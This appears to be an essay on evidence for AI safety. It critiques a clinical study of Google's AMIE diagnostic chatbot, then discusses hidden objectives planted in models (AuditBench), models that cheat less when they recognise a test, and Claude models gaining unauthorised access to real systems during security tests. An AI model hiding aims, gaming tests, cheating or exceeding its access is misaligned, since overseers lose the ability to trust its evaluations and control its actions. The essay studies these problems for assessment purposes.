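Google's AMIE had outscored doctors in consultations with actors playing patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred adults with urgent appointments chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before their visit. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it for any of four reasons, such as a risk of clinical harm. The clinician who later saw the patient received a transcript and a summary.

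Ninety-eight of the patients kept their appointments. Panels of three physicians then judged the diagnoses and treatment plans from AMIE and from the clinic without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but they rated the clinic's plans as significantly more practical and better value for money.

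The blinding was weaker than Brodeur and colleagues suggest. They shortened the longer list of diagnoses in each case to match the other and used an AI to put the plans into a common format. The raters guessed the source in 84 per cent of cases and were correct in 59 per cent of all cases, so they were right about 70 per cent of the times they guessed, which is above chance. Shortening the lists also removed part of what AMIE had told patients, since its lists were usually longer.

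The clinicians could examine patients, consult their records and read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. The comparison therefore favoured the clinicians, and the transcript may have helped them reach some of their diagnoses.

The study also checked AMIE's diagnoses without relying on the raters' opinions. Eight weeks after the appointments, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output used the patients' records to establish a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 90 per cent of patients. It was in the top three for 75 per cent and first for 56 per cent. Nobody scored the clinicians' own lists this way, so the study can't show whether they were more accurate than AMIE's.

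This check is less independent than MYCIN's laboratory results. For 52 of the 98 patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis. Many urgent complaints clear up by themselves, and the record then contains only the clinician's opinion, which AMIE's suggestions may have influenced. AMIE was also highly accurate for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test confirmed, though slightly less so than for the rest.

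None of the supervising physicians had to stop a conversation. By the formula above, a hundred conversations without a stop put the true rate of stops at no more than about 3 per cent. But after 50 conversations the researchers replaced the underlying model with a smaller, faster one because AMIE was responding too slowly, so the limit for either version is about 6 per cent. A conversation could also contain errors without meeting the criteria for a stop. In one, AMIE said that a patient's past operation was still to come, and the supervisor had to correct it.

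The limit applies only to patients like those who took part. The study left out emergencies, pregnant patients and people seeking help with their mental health, and none of the participants turned out to need emergency care. It therefore offers no evidence on whether AMIE would send a real patient to hospital in time. Two further patients had to leave the study partway through the chat because one turned out to want to discuss a pregnancy and the other a mental health problem, although the clinic's booking records gave different reasons for their visits. A scripted scenario would include such a mismatch only if its writer had thought of it.

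Patients rated AMIE's manner lower than actors had in earlier studies, and lower than the physicians who read the transcripts did. Fewer than half thought AMIE would keep their information confidential. An actor has no private medical history at stake and may not give the question much thought. Even these patients may not have behaved quite as they would at home, since they knew a doctor was watching.

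### Hidden objectives

A system can also perform its task well while pursuing an aim unknown to its users. Imagine that the referral-letter program favours a hospital group that has paid its maker, but only for hip replacements. If none of the sixty test patients needs a hip replacement, the program's letters will be identical to those of a program without this bias. No judge can distinguish two programs that give the same answers to every question in the test. More questions would reduce the risk, but testers can never try every possible input. Asking the program about its aims is not a reliable check either, because a false denial can be worded exactly like a true one.

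In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an investigator finds a hidden behaviour known to exist. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. The models rarely admitted to these behaviours when asked. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. When it could use only ordinary chat, its guesses included the right answer in 35.5 per cent of attempts.

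The investigator's success depended on whether the behaviour appeared in everyday answers. It reliably spotted flattery and self-promotion. It found a planted behaviour involving animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64.

Extra tools helped to varying degrees. The best one raised the success rate to 58 per cent by using a second AI to write many different openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text instead of as chat replies. Five interpretability tools, which examine the activity inside a model, raised success from 40 to 47 per cent on average on one group of models. They made almost no difference on another group, which had learned its behaviours from example conversations instead of written descriptions. Some tools turned up useful evidence that the investigator ignored or misread.

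A panel of experts might do better than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small and fairly old model. But the investigator knew there was something to find and had ten guesses, advantages that judges in a validation study usually lack.

These figures give an idea of how little reassurance a fruitless search provides. Suppose an evaluator starts by thinking that there is a 10 per cent chance that a system has a hidden behaviour of this kind. If the investigator uses only chat, finds nothing and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls to

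(0.1 × 0.645) / (0.1 × 0.645 + 0.9) ≈ 6.7 per cent

It falls to about 4.5 per cent with the best tool. These numbers are only illustrative, because real hidden objectives may be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

### Models that recognise a test

The 3/n bound relies on a system behaving the same way in use as in the test. That is a safe assumption for the Ornithologist, whose rules give the same answer whoever is asking, but less safe for recent language models, which can often distinguish a test from ordinary use.

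In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a quick experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Claude Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The post describes the work as very tentative, and this comparison used only one task. It also reports that Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most tasks in a benchmark designed to tempt it, yet exploited a flaw in the scoring of an ordinary programming task.

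Models do not always mention that they suspect a test, so Anthropic also uses interpretability to look for signs of suspicion in their internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, the internal evidence suggested that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which anyone relying on the audit needs to know.

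If a model is more careful when its input looks like a test, adding more test cases will not correct the result. Three thousand clean letters would show only how the program behaves when specialists appear to be checking its work. The company could reduce the difference between behaviour in the test and in normal use by drawing its test cases from real requests and presenting them exactly as they normally arrive.

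### Evidence from training and use

Besides a model's answers, developers can examine its training records, which show which examples it learned from and what it was rewarded for. If the records showed that the letter-writing program had learned from letters that nearly all recommended one hospital group, the company would know to test for favouritism. The records can't establish what the model learned from those letters, so they are more useful for deciding what to test than for ruling a problem out.

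Monitoring covers the cases that arise in use, including those no tester thought of. The hospital could ask its specialists to report every faulty letter and check a random sample of the rest against patients' records. It would soon have thousands of cases instead of sixty, although some patients might receive a bad letter before anyone noticed.

Stored records also let developers search again when they learn of a new kind of failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January 2026, because it overlooked a set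 of transcripts. Anthropic found the fourth only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The wider search is much better evidence than the first because it found all four known incidents again. But four incidents are too few to measure how often it would miss one, and a search for signs of internet access would not reveal an unrelated fault.

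Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines several of these kinds of evidence to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It draws on experience with earlier models, how the company trained the current ones, tests of their behaviour and monitoring of their use inside the company. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

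METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

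Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. The first reason will weaken as the models improve, even if every test of their behaviour gives the same result.
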